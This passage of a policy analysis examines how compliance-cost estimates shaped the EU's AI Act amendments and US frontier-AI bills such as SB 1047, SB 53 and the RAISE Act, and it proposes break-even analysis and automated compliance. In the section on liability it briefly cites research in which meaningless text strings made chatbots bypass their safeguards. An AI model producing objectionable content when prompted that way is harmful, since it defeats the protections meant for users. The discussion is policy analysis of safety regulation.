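The first two rows account for about 98% of the total, and the evidence for both comes mainly from one survey. The Commission invited companies that had joined its voluntary AI Pact to answer multiple-choice questions in the second half of September 2025. It received 44 responses, and firms could choose which sections to answer.

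Some of the smaller figures are also unreliable. To count the mid-sized firms, the Commission started with 38,000 firms slightly too large to qualify as small or medium-sized. It assumed that 41% of them use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers have a high-risk system. Those assumptions give about 520 firms, but the Commission's count was 1,250. It seems to have forgotten to apply the 41%, since leaving it out gives roughly 1,270. With 520 firms, the saving would be about €1 million.

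### A thousand euros of training

The AI literacy duty requires firms that supply or use AI to ensure their staff understand it well enough. Legislators added it during negotiations, so the 2021 estimates didn't cover it. It has applied since February 2025. The Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. Firms that use high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight only to trained staff.

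In the survey, 36% of those who answered put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 28% put it higher. The European Commission judged that the average firm would spend much less, because large companies were over-represented and many firms would train their staff anyway. Both arguments are sensible, but neither implies a specific figure. The Commission chose "up to EUR 1 000" without a calculation, and each €100 change in that figure changes the total by €22 million.

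Removing the duty to train staff saves firms money only to the extent that they then do less. Firms that would train their staff just as much without the duty save nothing, except perhaps on legal advice and record-keeping. If firms would each cut €1,000 of training, their employees lose that training. The Commission expected the saving to reach €1.24 billion by 2030 if 75% of firms used AI, but wider use would also mean that more employees needed to understand AI.

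Firms had a legitimate complaint about uncertainty. Just over half of the firms that answered said the duty had increased their costs because they didn't know what it required, even though they already trained their staff. Guidance on what was sufficient to comply might have removed much of that cost while keeping the duty. The Commission stated that the duty did not achieve its objective, but its evidence was about uncertainty and cost, not what employees had learned.

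The Commission counted all of this as an administrative saving towards its target of €37.5 billion a year. But under the definition in its handbook, most of the cost of teaching employees about AI is closer to an adjustment cost, because it doesn't come from producing or supplying information. The target should give officials little reason to cut a training duty, but if they classify training as administration, cutting the duty counts towards the target.

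### Where the 34% came from

To value the delay, the Commission estimated how much more the high-risk requirements would cost without harmonised standards. The European Commission reported the survey answers as percentages and concluded that the average increase was 34%, without showing the calculation. Its figure can be reproduced exactly by counting "over 80%" as 80%, taking the midpoint of each other range, and counting firms that gave no figure as zero:

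0.20 × 80% + 0.1333 × 65% + 0.2667 × 35% + 0.40 × 0% = 34%

The last term is hard to defend, because a firm that cannot estimate an increase has not reported an increase of zero. The table shows how much the result depends on such choices.

| Treatment of the answers | Average increase | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent method of the Commission | 34% | €68–204 million |
| Lowest value in each range | 28% | €56–168 million |
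| "Over 80%" counted as 150% | 48% | €96–288 million |
| Firms without a figure left out | 57% | €113–340 million |

The percentages are consistent with either 15 respondents, nine of whom gave a figure, or 30 respondents, 18 of whom did. If there were 15, the estimated saving would have been up to €32 million a year higher if one more firm had answered "over 80%" instead of giving no figure. The firms were also guessing about requirements that did not yet apply, at a time when many businesses were asking for a delay.

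The Commission multiplied the 34% by its 2021 estimate, although it wrote that there were no reliable calculations of what firms were spending. At a meeting that September, a business association put the cost of compliance at €100,000 per high-risk project, ten times the Commission's 2021 maximum for a firm that follows standard procedures. The association's figure may include a new quality management system. If that figure was typical, both the cost of the Act and the saving from delay were far larger than the figures in the Commission's table.

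The Commission also treated the saving from the delay as permanent. To estimate the whole digital package's effect by 2029, it added three years of yearly savings to the one-off savings, which gave €5.05 billion. It counted €204 million a year from the delay, or €612 million in total. But the delay lasts 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, which at the same yearly rate would save €204 million to €272 million, less than half of what the Commission counted. Once the standards exist, firms no longer pay extra to comply without them, whether or not the rules are delayed.

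The Commission's figure is too low in another respect, because a firm that does nothing until the new date postpones its whole compliance cost, not just the extra 34%. For most firms, the delay postpones the cost without reducing it.

### What the Commission left unpriced

The Commission did not quantify the effects on the public. Its staff wrote that the delay could "slightly delay" the Act's social benefits and could also postpone its protection of fundamental rights. They weighed this against the risk that unworkable or extremely costly rules would restrict firms' freedom to conduct a business, and found the delay proportionate. In the proposal itself, the Commission wrote that it expected no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the amendments did not alter which systems the Act covers or what those systems must do. That is true of the text of the requirements, but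 a job applicant in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original timetable would have provided.

Some systems may never have to meet the requirements. The Act exempts most systems already on the market when the requirements begin, so the delay adds 16 months of new products to the exempt group. A private employer could buy a CV screener in 2027 and use it for years without its maker ever having to meet the testing requirements. The Commission did not estimate how many systems this would affect.

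The Commission also left some benefits to firms out of its estimates. It proposed letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, previously available only to firms with fewer than ten employees. It expected about 7,000 more firms to benefit but did not estimate how much they would save. If each saved only €10,000, the total would be €70 million, slightly more than the lower estimate for the delay. The quality system is probably the largest cost for a small firm starting from nothing, so this could be the most useful change for such firms.

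Other parts of the proposal would have made testing easier. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, and the AI Act originally made an exception only for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The Commission proposed extending the exception to all AI systems and models. It also wanted more trials of AI in real conditions. Developers checking whether a system discriminates may benefit more from usable data than from lower paperwork costs.

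### Who asked for what

Business associations and companies sent 63% of the 512 responses to the Commission's call for evidence on the package. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) sent 9%, trade unions 2% and consumer organisations under 2%. Most businesses that commented on the high-risk rules, especially large ones, wanted more time. Almost all the NGOs opposed a delay, as did some standards bodies and citizens, who warned that it would discourage firms from investing in compliance. That warning is also about cost, because a firm that has already paid for testing loses part of its advantage if its competitors can wait.

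Smaller firms asked instead for help with compliance. In a separate consultation of 106 businesses, most of them small, the most popular forms of help were templates and toolkits (33%), free advice from a contact point (27%) and staff training (23%). Many small firms that responded to the call for evidence also wanted guidance and subsidised assessments, not necessarily a change in the law. A delay gives them time, but they still have to work out what the tests should be.

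Parliament and the Council adopted the delay in 2026. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk requirements start once standards or other guidance were available, or on a final date at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which make planning easier for firms. But if the standards are late again, firms will face the extra cost that the Commission had counted as a saving.

### Did cost drive the changes?

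The Commission's 2025 proposal left the requirements for accuracy and robustness alone and tried to remove those for training, registration and some documentation. This does not fit the claim that officials cut expensive tests and keep cheap documents. It is closer to what one would expect from a target for administrative savings, but the target can't explain the whole package. Removing registration would have contributed almost nothing to it, and the relief that was probably worth most to small firms had no savings estimate.

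The registration proposal also shows how a duty can look wasteful when officials ignore its purpose. The European Commission argued that the burden was unjustified because exempted systems pose no significant risk. But makers decide for themselves whether their systems pose such a risk, and here a €100 documentation duty helps enforce a testing duty that costs thousands. Without the register, authorities will have trouble finding makers who wrongly claimed the exemption and so avoided the tests.

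The delay covers all the high-risk requirements, so it affected tests and documents equally. The official record includes a cost estimate for the delay, but officials and legislators also cited missing standards and unprepared authorities. Firms had been asking for more time since at least the spring consultation, months before the survey produced the 34% figure. The estimate probably helped the Commission present the delay as a saving but did little to cause it.

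The 2021 decision on outside assessment is better evidence for the influence of cost. The Commission judged that outside assessment would protect people more effectively, but cited lower spending as a reason to limit it. The shortage of experienced assessors was also a serious obstacle, and more money would not have removed it quickly. The Commission never estimated how many discriminatory systems outside assessors would catch that makers would miss, so it could not tell whether the extra protection was worth the fee.

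## Why do US frontier laws ask for disclosure more than testing?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers assess their most powerful models before release and hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they manage risks but lets them choose their own tests and does not require an audit. The reasons Newsom gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not include compliance costs, and the fiscal estimates for both bills covered only the state's own spending. Compliance costs could still help explain the change, since an outside audit could cost a developer from several hundred thousand dollars to several million a year.

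### How the duties changed

Every bill in the table requires, or would have required, large developers to publish a safety framework. The bills differ more in what else they require.

| Bill | Assessment before release | Independent audit | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Assess the model for "critical harm" and keep test records that outsiders could replicate | Yearly from 2026 | 72 hours |
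| California SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Report on any risk assessment | Yearly from 2030 | 15 days |
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Summarise risk assessments made under the developer's own framework | None, but disclose any use of outside evaluators | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Describe the testing procedure and keep the results | None | 72 hours |
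| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to SB 53 | None, but disclose any use of outside evaluators | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Similar to SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. CSIS reports that legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, which New York legislators dropped after strong opposition.

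The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would also have let developers choose their own testing procedure. But it would have required them to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. New York legislators passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* says that neither SB 53 nor that version of the RAISE Act explicitly requires any specific test.

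SB 53 still has some force, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the developer promises a test there, it must run the test or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine corresponds to the penalty for shelving a plan in Coglianese and Lazer's model. But a thorough set of tests could cost more than one such fine, and a developer that wants to test less can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Bad publicity may therefore deter developers more than the fine does.

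The audits in the July draft of SB 53 would have assessed whether developers had substantially followed their own safety protocols, without testing the models themselves. When legislators removed the audits, they removed an independent check on whether the published documents were accurate.

The California and New York bills also differ in whom they cover and how large the fines are.

| Bill | Whom it covers | Highest fine |
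|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, and operators of large computing clusters | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations |
| SB 53, July draft | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with more than $100 million in revenue | $10 million |
| SB 53, signed | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | $1 million |
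| RAISE Act, passed | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing for such models | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in revenue | $1 million for a first violation |

These fines are not directly comparable. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, 10% of the computing cost would have been at least $10 million. But the state could have collected it only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's smaller fines apply even when a developer fails to publish a document.

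### Claims about cost

Supporters and opponents both made claims about cost, but none of these claims included a calculation of what developers would pay. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, that the requirements "are not onerous". They argued that the bill covered only models with more than $100 million in computing costs, and that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments.

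That argument relies on business-as-usual cost but gives no figures. It is plausible for the assessments. But the June version also required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, which would have been a new expense and could have delayed releases. By August, legislators had replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, which would have started two years earlier but would not have held up a release.

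The closest thing to an economic analysis came from the bill's opponents. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce publicised, predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. Encina did not estimate the cost of a test or an audit, and conceded that the loss to California was hard to quantify. Its figures mostly measured the state's existing industry, such as the $27.4 billion invested in Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023.

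The consultants also counted $1.86 billion in state income tax from a research industry with 111,259 workers. That category covers most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, so many of those workers probably had nothing to do with AI. The consultants reported a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it was 132%. Even correct figures would only have measured how much California could lose if the industry left, not how likely it was to leave. Moving might not have helped a company anyway, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained, not where it was based.

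Official estimates covered the state's costs. Legislative staff expected SB 1047 to cost up to $10 million a year, according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that SB 53 would cost the Department of Justice about $2 million a year, including the cost of eight staff, and that planning the computing cluster would cost $2.5 million. The bill still included audits at that point, but the committee gave no figure for what they would cost developers.

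An estimate of state spending can discourage legislators from creating a regulator. SB 1047 would originally have created a state division to accredit auditors and review developers' certificates, but legislators removed it in the Appropriations Committee, describing the change as streamlining. The estimate gave them little reason to drop the audits, because developers would have paid for those.

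The arguments over SB 53 contained just as few numbers. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors described it as "low-burden" and its requirements as minimal compared with what companies already did. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of a "heavy administrative burden" on start-ups and smaller companies. Its complaint was about the planning and documentation duties, so requirements to produce documents also drew objections about cost. But a bill aimed at models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train could have affected few start-ups.

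A rough estimate would have been easy to make because so few companies are involved. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight. If a yearly audit cost $0.7 million to $4.6 million per company, eight companies would pay a total of $6 million to $37 million a year. Legislators could have compared that with the companies' revenue or with the harm they hoped to prevent.

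### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models by their size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to basic functions. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about how AI was developing. He did not single out the tests or the audits, and he agreed that California should require safety protocols.

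SB 53 did little to answer the objection about size. Legislators kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and limited most duties to companies with high revenue, so small developers of dangerous models are still exempt. The expert working group that Newsom appointed after the veto had advised against thresholds based on developer size. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that size was not his only concern in 2024.

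Economic arguments probably had some influence. Newsom began his message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. Encina Advisors had used the same count, from a Forbes list, in its study a month earlier. Newsom could have found it elsewhere, but he was clearly thinking about what California might lose. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) listed leading California Democrats in Congress among the bill's opponents, including the former House speaker. So Newsom may have been worried about losing an industry, or about opposing his own party, even if he thought the tests were affordable.

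### What legislators removed in 2025

Legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. They removed the audit requirement, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments of models used only inside the company, and instead send summaries to the state in confidence.

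Removing the audits is the change that best fits an explanation based on cost, but two details weaken that explanation. The audits would not have begun until 2030, so removing them saved developers nothing for more than four years. Legislators also dropped them in the same round of changes that raised the revenue threshold, which limited the bill to the companies best able to pay for audits. An audit costing $0.7 million to $4.6 million would take 0.7% to 4.6% of revenue at a company with revenue of $100 million, but 0.14% to 0.9% at one with $500 million.

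Other changes saved companies little money. A developer that must still assess the risks of internal models spends about as much whether it publishes the result or sends a summary to the state. Legislators also took whistleblower protection away from contractors, including outside red-teamers and auditors. These changes make more sense as responses to worries about secrecy and legal exposure.

A joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet supports this reading. The groups asked for stronger protection of trade secrets, a 60-day period to correct violations and smaller fines for what they called paperwork errors. They also wanted the bill to cover small developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. But the version they were writing about no longer required audits, so the letter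 doesn't show how much the cost of audits had worried them earlier.

### Liability and immature tests

Anthropic supported SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic and several competitors already published safety frameworks and reports on their models, so the bill would require little new work from Anthropic. It argued that a legal duty would still be useful, because competition might otherwise lead companies to disclose less.

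Large developers already test their models, so requiring tests would also cost them little extra. If cost were their main concern, they would probably have objected to mandatory tests only slightly more than to mandatory disclosure. A testing duty adds the risk that a court or regulator will find the tests inadequate. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages as well as fines, and would have banned the release of models with unreasonable risks.

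Encina Advisors based its prediction of an exodus mainly on this uncertainty about liability. It cited 2023 research in which strings of apparently meaningless text made several leading chatbots produce objectionable content. If a model's safeguards can fail in ways nobody anticipated, a developer might be unable to affirm that the model poses no unreasonable risk. The version of SB 1047 that passed two weeks later required reasonable care rather than proof of safety, which addressed part of the objection. But nobody could predict what a court would consider reasonable, because developers had no agreed testing standard.

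Legislators also dropped duties that involved neither tests nor documents. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS describes as one of the bill's most controversial parts. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. Opponents objected to outside control over models more generally.

### Disclosure as a first step

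Some supporters saw disclosure as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. Committee staff quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that early rules might prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Brookings described SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that future regulation will need.

This argument explains why legislators wanted developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but not why they removed the audits, which would also have produced evidence. Newsom's working group had recommended independent evaluation as well as transparency, and the committee's staff noted that the audits had been in line with the group's advice.

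Disclosure is also of limited use if developers have not run the tests. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index*, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities that could help with threats such as biological terrorism or cyberattacks. Under SB 53, legislators may learn from published frameworks which large developers test too little, but they would still not know how dangerous those developers' models were.

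They may also learn less about the tests themselves. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Its successor, SB 53, dropped requirements to disclose testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Detailed test records cost little to keep once a company has run the tests, and they would have been especially useful for building evidence.

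### Pressure from Washington

The federal government gave states another reason to choose lighter rules. In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. In July the White House recommended directing AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December a presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that same month, and later amendments brought it closer to SB 53. Federal pressure may have encouraged this, but matching California's law also lets companies reuse much of the same framework in both states, which lowers the cost of paperwork without removing a safeguard. That saving cannot justify the lower fines or the removal of outside evaluation.

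Federal pressure continued in March 2026, when the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered cumbersome. A few months later, Illinois legislators approved mandatory audits.

### Why did the audits survive in Illinois?

The audits that Illinois SB 315 requires would probably cost about as much as the ones California dropped, so cost alone probably doesn't explain why only Illinois kept them.

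CSIS reports that they kept the duty but gives neither their reasons nor an estimate of what the audits will cost. The timing suggests a possible explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, then briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, but settled on a voluntary system in June.

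By then the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Illinois legislators could point to a specific danger and to developers that had already accepted some outside testing. California legislators had weaker versions of both arguments in September 2025.

Illinois also had less to fear from companies leaving. California had most of the leading private AI companies, so a warning that they would leave was alarming even without an estimate of how many would go. Most of the companies that must pay for an Illinois audit probably have their main offices elsewhere, so their employees and investors have less influence on Illinois legislators than on California's.

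The start date may have helped, since it gives auditors until 2028 to recruit staff and agree on methods. But California dropped its audit requirement even though the audits would not have started until 2030. Legislators could also have dealt with a shortage of auditors without removing the duty. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to outside evaluation, except when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators or the model is similar to one already considered safe.

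Once the Illinois audits start, similar requirements elsewhere should cost developers less to meet. If California or New York accepted the same standard, a developer could send them its Illinois audit report for little more than the cost of filing. But the audits have not begun, and legislators could still postpone them, as the EU did with its requirements for high-risk systems.

### How much did cost matter?

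Concern about compliance costs would explain only some of the cuts. California and New York removed expensive outside evaluation and kept published frameworks, as one would expect if legislators were trying to save companies money. But they also removed cheap duties. California dropped SB 1047's requirement for replicable test records, its protections for contractors who report dangers, and its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. The ban would have cost nothing to a developer whose model was safe.

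Nobody measured the benefits of the duties, so it's unclear whether an estimate of benefits would have kept the audit requirements in place. But CSIS describes whistleblower protections as highly effective and cheap, and New York legislators still removed them from the RAISE Act. High benefits and low costs were evidently not enough to protect a duty that companies or legislators disliked for other reasons.

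The stated reasons offer little support either. Newsom mentioned innovation but not compliance costs, and the committee explained the 2025 cuts only as a response to opposition. Warnings about burden and lost jobs probably made stricter bills harder to pass, but they included no estimate that legislators could have used to decide which duties to cut.

Legislators seem to have settled on duties that mostly matched what the largest developers already did, which also explains why the laws add little cost. Developers resisted the duties that would have let outsiders judge their decisions, and cheaper audits would not have removed that objection.

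## How could costs be estimated without distorting the rules?

Officials and legislators narrowed AI rules in Europe and the United States without comparing what a duty cost with the harm it prevented. Usually they couldn't, because nobody had put a value on the harm. Some methods allow the comparison without that value, and others reduce the cost of compliance or move it away from firms.

### Break-even analysis

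In a break-even analysis, an official works out how large a rule's benefits would have to be to justify its cost, instead of estimating the benefits themselves. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls this threshold analysis and recommends it in Circular A-4, its guidance for federal agencies. OMB revised the circular in 2023 but withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

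Suppose a testing duty costs AI developers €30 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would do €10 billion of damage. The official divides the cost by the damage:

€30 million ÷ €10 billion = 0.003

The duty is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.7%.

The official then has to judge whether the tests could reduce the risk that much. They prevent harm only if they detect a danger and the developer acts on the result. If the yearly chance of harm is 1%, the tests catch 60% of dangerous models, and developers fix half of those, the chance falls by 1% × 60% × 50% = 0.3 percentage points, which is just enough for the duty to break even. A rule that made developers fix every danger they found would double the benefit, but it would also cost them more.

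The result depends heavily on the size of the harm.

| Damage from the disaster | Fall in yearly chance needed | Share of disasters to prevent if the yearly chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 3 points | Impossible |
| €10 billion | 0.3 points | 30% |
| €100 billion | 0.03 points | 3% |

The same method works for real proposals. Yearly audits of eight frontier developers would cost roughly $6 million to $37 million a year in total. To justify that cost, the audits would have to lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.06 to 0.37 percentage points. California's legislators could have debated whether a reduction of that size was plausible before they removed the audits from SB 53.

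Break-even analysis is easier for a CV screener, because the harm is frequent and small. If an unfair rejection costs an applicant €1,000 on average, the €10,733 that Renda and colleagues estimated for accuracy and robustness is worthwhile if it prevents 11 unfair rejections. Many employers receive thousands of applications, so preventing 11 seems easy if the system has a real bias.

### When nobody can judge the probability

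Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, championed the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He considers it most helpful when officials can at least say that the benefits are above or below some limit. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied that officials who can't estimate a risk may not be able to set reliable limits on it either. American agencies had failed to foresee that terrorists might use passenger jets as weapons, or that a deep-water oil rig might have a massive blowout. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may also start to treat a small risk as zero.

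Farber was particularly worried about unlikely but very large effects. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that a test lowers the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance that the danger is much greater and the test lowers it by 3 points. The test will probably fall short of the 0.3 points it needs to break even. But the average reduction is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.39 points, so requiring the test is worthwhile. An official who asked only whether the test would probably break even would wrongly reject it.

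In 2007 RAND combined break-even analysis with a probabilistic model of terrorist attacks to help the Department of Homeland Security assess its rules. A similar model for AI disasters would have much less history to draw on.

Without a usable probability, officials can still use cost estimates to choose between ways of reaching the same level of safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this position on AI, drawing on Sunstein's view that for potential catastrophes with unknown probabilities, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". It also quotes the opposing view of McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits.

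A margin of safety doesn't determine how much legislators should spend, and choosing the cheapest method is safe only if the methods are equivalent. A written plan may look like a cheaper version of a test but reveal much less. If officials still can't decide, Farber suggests they could look to the statute's purpose. Break-even analysis remains useful in such cases because it shows what legislators would have to believe to support or reject a duty.

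### What removing a duty loses

Officials could also report the costs of documents and tests separately, and state beside each saving what the public would lose. The Commission's 2025 savings table did not list these losses. The table below lists them for two of the Commission's proposed changes and for the accuracy and robustness requirement, which the Commission did not propose to remove.

| Duty removed | Saving for firms | What the public loses | The duty is worth keeping if |
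|---|---|---|---|
| Registering exempted systems (documents) | €148,500 a year | A way to find firms that wrongly claim the exemption | it leads authorities to two such systems a year |
| AI literacy (training) | €222.75 million a year | Any training that firms stop providing | it prevents €1,000 of harm a year per firm |
| Accuracy and robustness (mainly tests) | About €80 million | Systems that firms would have corrected | it prevents €10,733 of harm per system |

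Only the first row assumes a value for the harm. It uses €100,000 per wrongly exempted system, the figure in the invented example of CV-screening software, but readers can substitute another. If the harm were €10,000 per system, registration would have to lead authorities to 15 wrongly exempted systems a year, about 1% of the 1,485 registrations in the Commission's count. The last row assumes that each of the 7,425 firms in the Commission's count has one system and would not otherwise test it.

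Duties often depend on each other. Tests, for example, depend on the records that inspectors check. Officials should therefore ask what the public would lose if they removed one duty and kept the others, and do the same for any combination they might remove. Some duties, such as risk assessments, involve both testing and writing, so officials would also have to separate the hours spent on each.

### Ranges and later measurements

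A range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure, but combining extreme assumptions can make it too wide. The estimated cost of registering exempted systems ranges from about €22,000 a year, with every doubtful assumption set low, to €4.2 million, with every one set high. If each of the five assumptions behind the upper figure had a one-in-five chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right only one time in 3,125. Officials could instead draw a value for each assumption at random, repeat the calculation thousands of times and report the range that contains 90% of the results. They should also publish the average, since a few very high outcomes can raise it well above the most likely cost.

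Advocates will still quote whichever end of a range suits them, as Mueller did with "up to €400,000". Officials can also use uncertainty selectively. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of a rule because the estimates were too uncertain. Cost forecasts have often been wrong by large factors too, so uncertainty is a reason to show ranges for both costs and benefits rather than omit either.

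A planned review would replace some of these guesses with measurements. Before the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027, the Commission could pay a sample of firms to log their hours and invoices for testing, documentation and legal advice. It could repeat this in 2028 and 2029. Paying 100 firms €5,000 each would cost €500,000 a round, less than 0.2% of the yearly savings the Commission claimed for its AI amendments.

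The review should also record the results of the tests, such as how many makers of CV screeners retrained their software after testing it. A review that measured only spending would give legislators a better cost figure but no benefit to compare it with. The review would also have to check whether firms had complied. It would come too late to affect the first version of the rule, so legislators would have to be willing to revisit it.

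### Trials with real firms

Governments can learn something before a rule takes effect by trying out a draft. In mid-2022 Open Loop, a Meta-supported programme, ran a three-week trial of parts of the draft AI Act with partners from the Estonian and Maltese governments. Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, report that 53 AI companies used an online platform to answer multiple-choice and open questions about data quality, documentation, risk management and human oversight.

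Most participants found the provisions clear and feasible, but thought requiring complete and error-free data was highly unrealistic. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which asked for this only as far as possible. They were also unsure how to describe their systems in the technical documentation. When assessing risks, they focused more on technical causes, such as biased data, than on the effects on people, which suggests that a firm could complete a risk assessment and still miss its main purpose.

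The trial assessed whether the rules were understandable, feasible and effective, and it relied on what participants said they could do. To measure cost, a trial would need firms to write the documentation and run the tests while someone recorded the hours. The sample was also unusual because participants volunteered and included two law firms and companies that sell AI governance tools, which had less reason than most to find the Act unworkable. Meta had its own interest in the law.

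A regulatory sandbox, in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, could provide better cost measurements because the regulator sees the work as it happens. Andrade and Zarra concluded that sandboxes need collaboration, legal certainty and protection from enforcement to be effective. Those conditions also make sandboxes a poor guide to ordinary costs, because a firm with free advice and no fear of fines will probably spend less on lawyers than its competitors outside the sandbox.

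### What AI can automate

Compliance may also become much cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI agents will increasingly do the work that AI rules require. The two legal scholars usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they agree that automation would ease the trade-off between regulating too early and too late.

Current AI tools are well suited to much of the office work. Companies already sell AI products that track changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures or correspond with regulators. AI agents could also file transparency reports and design staff training.

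Some testing can also be automated. Some frontier developers already use AI models to look for flaws in other models, and software can run standard evaluations. Other costs are harder to reduce through automation. O'Keefe and Frazier give the examples of guarding a data centre, red-teaming that depends on human ingenuity, and a rule that makes developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights. In an article for Lawfare, they add that firms may still lose money by diverting resources from more productive uses.

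The tools firms can use today are much less impressive. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools for working out how the Act applies to a firm. The researchers collected 48 reports by describing six systems, including a CV screener, to eight of the tools. The tools covered the rules on risk categories fairly consistently, but their coverage of data governance, robustness and cybersecurity was much patchier. The tools' recommendations often repeated the law without specifying what to do next, and Tao and colleagues warned of a "false sense of compliance".

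That is evidence about cheap questionnaires more than about AI agents, since only two of the 12 tools used AI to do their work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. One program, the Inspector, would continually check an AI system against the law, and another, the Mechanic, would fix the problems the Inspector found. After every update to a CV screener, for example, the Inspector might compare how it ranks men and women, and the Mechanic might adjust the model if the gap grew. This would automate testing and redesign as well as paperwork.

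But it is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to verify information from suppliers a firm can't trust. A false finding of compliance is especially serious, because the Mechanic would then leave a harmful system alone.

### Rules that start when compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a duty until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is an invented bill to restrict exports of models that would help a beginner engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%, cost at most $10,000 per evaluation and be available to every covered firm on fair terms.

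A trigger limits the cost for every firm, while a size threshold only exempts small ones. It would also give software companies reason to expect a market for such tools. But O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous models might arrive before the tool does, and that officials may struggle to measure how much a tool would save. Someone could also use the tool to train a model to be dangerous.

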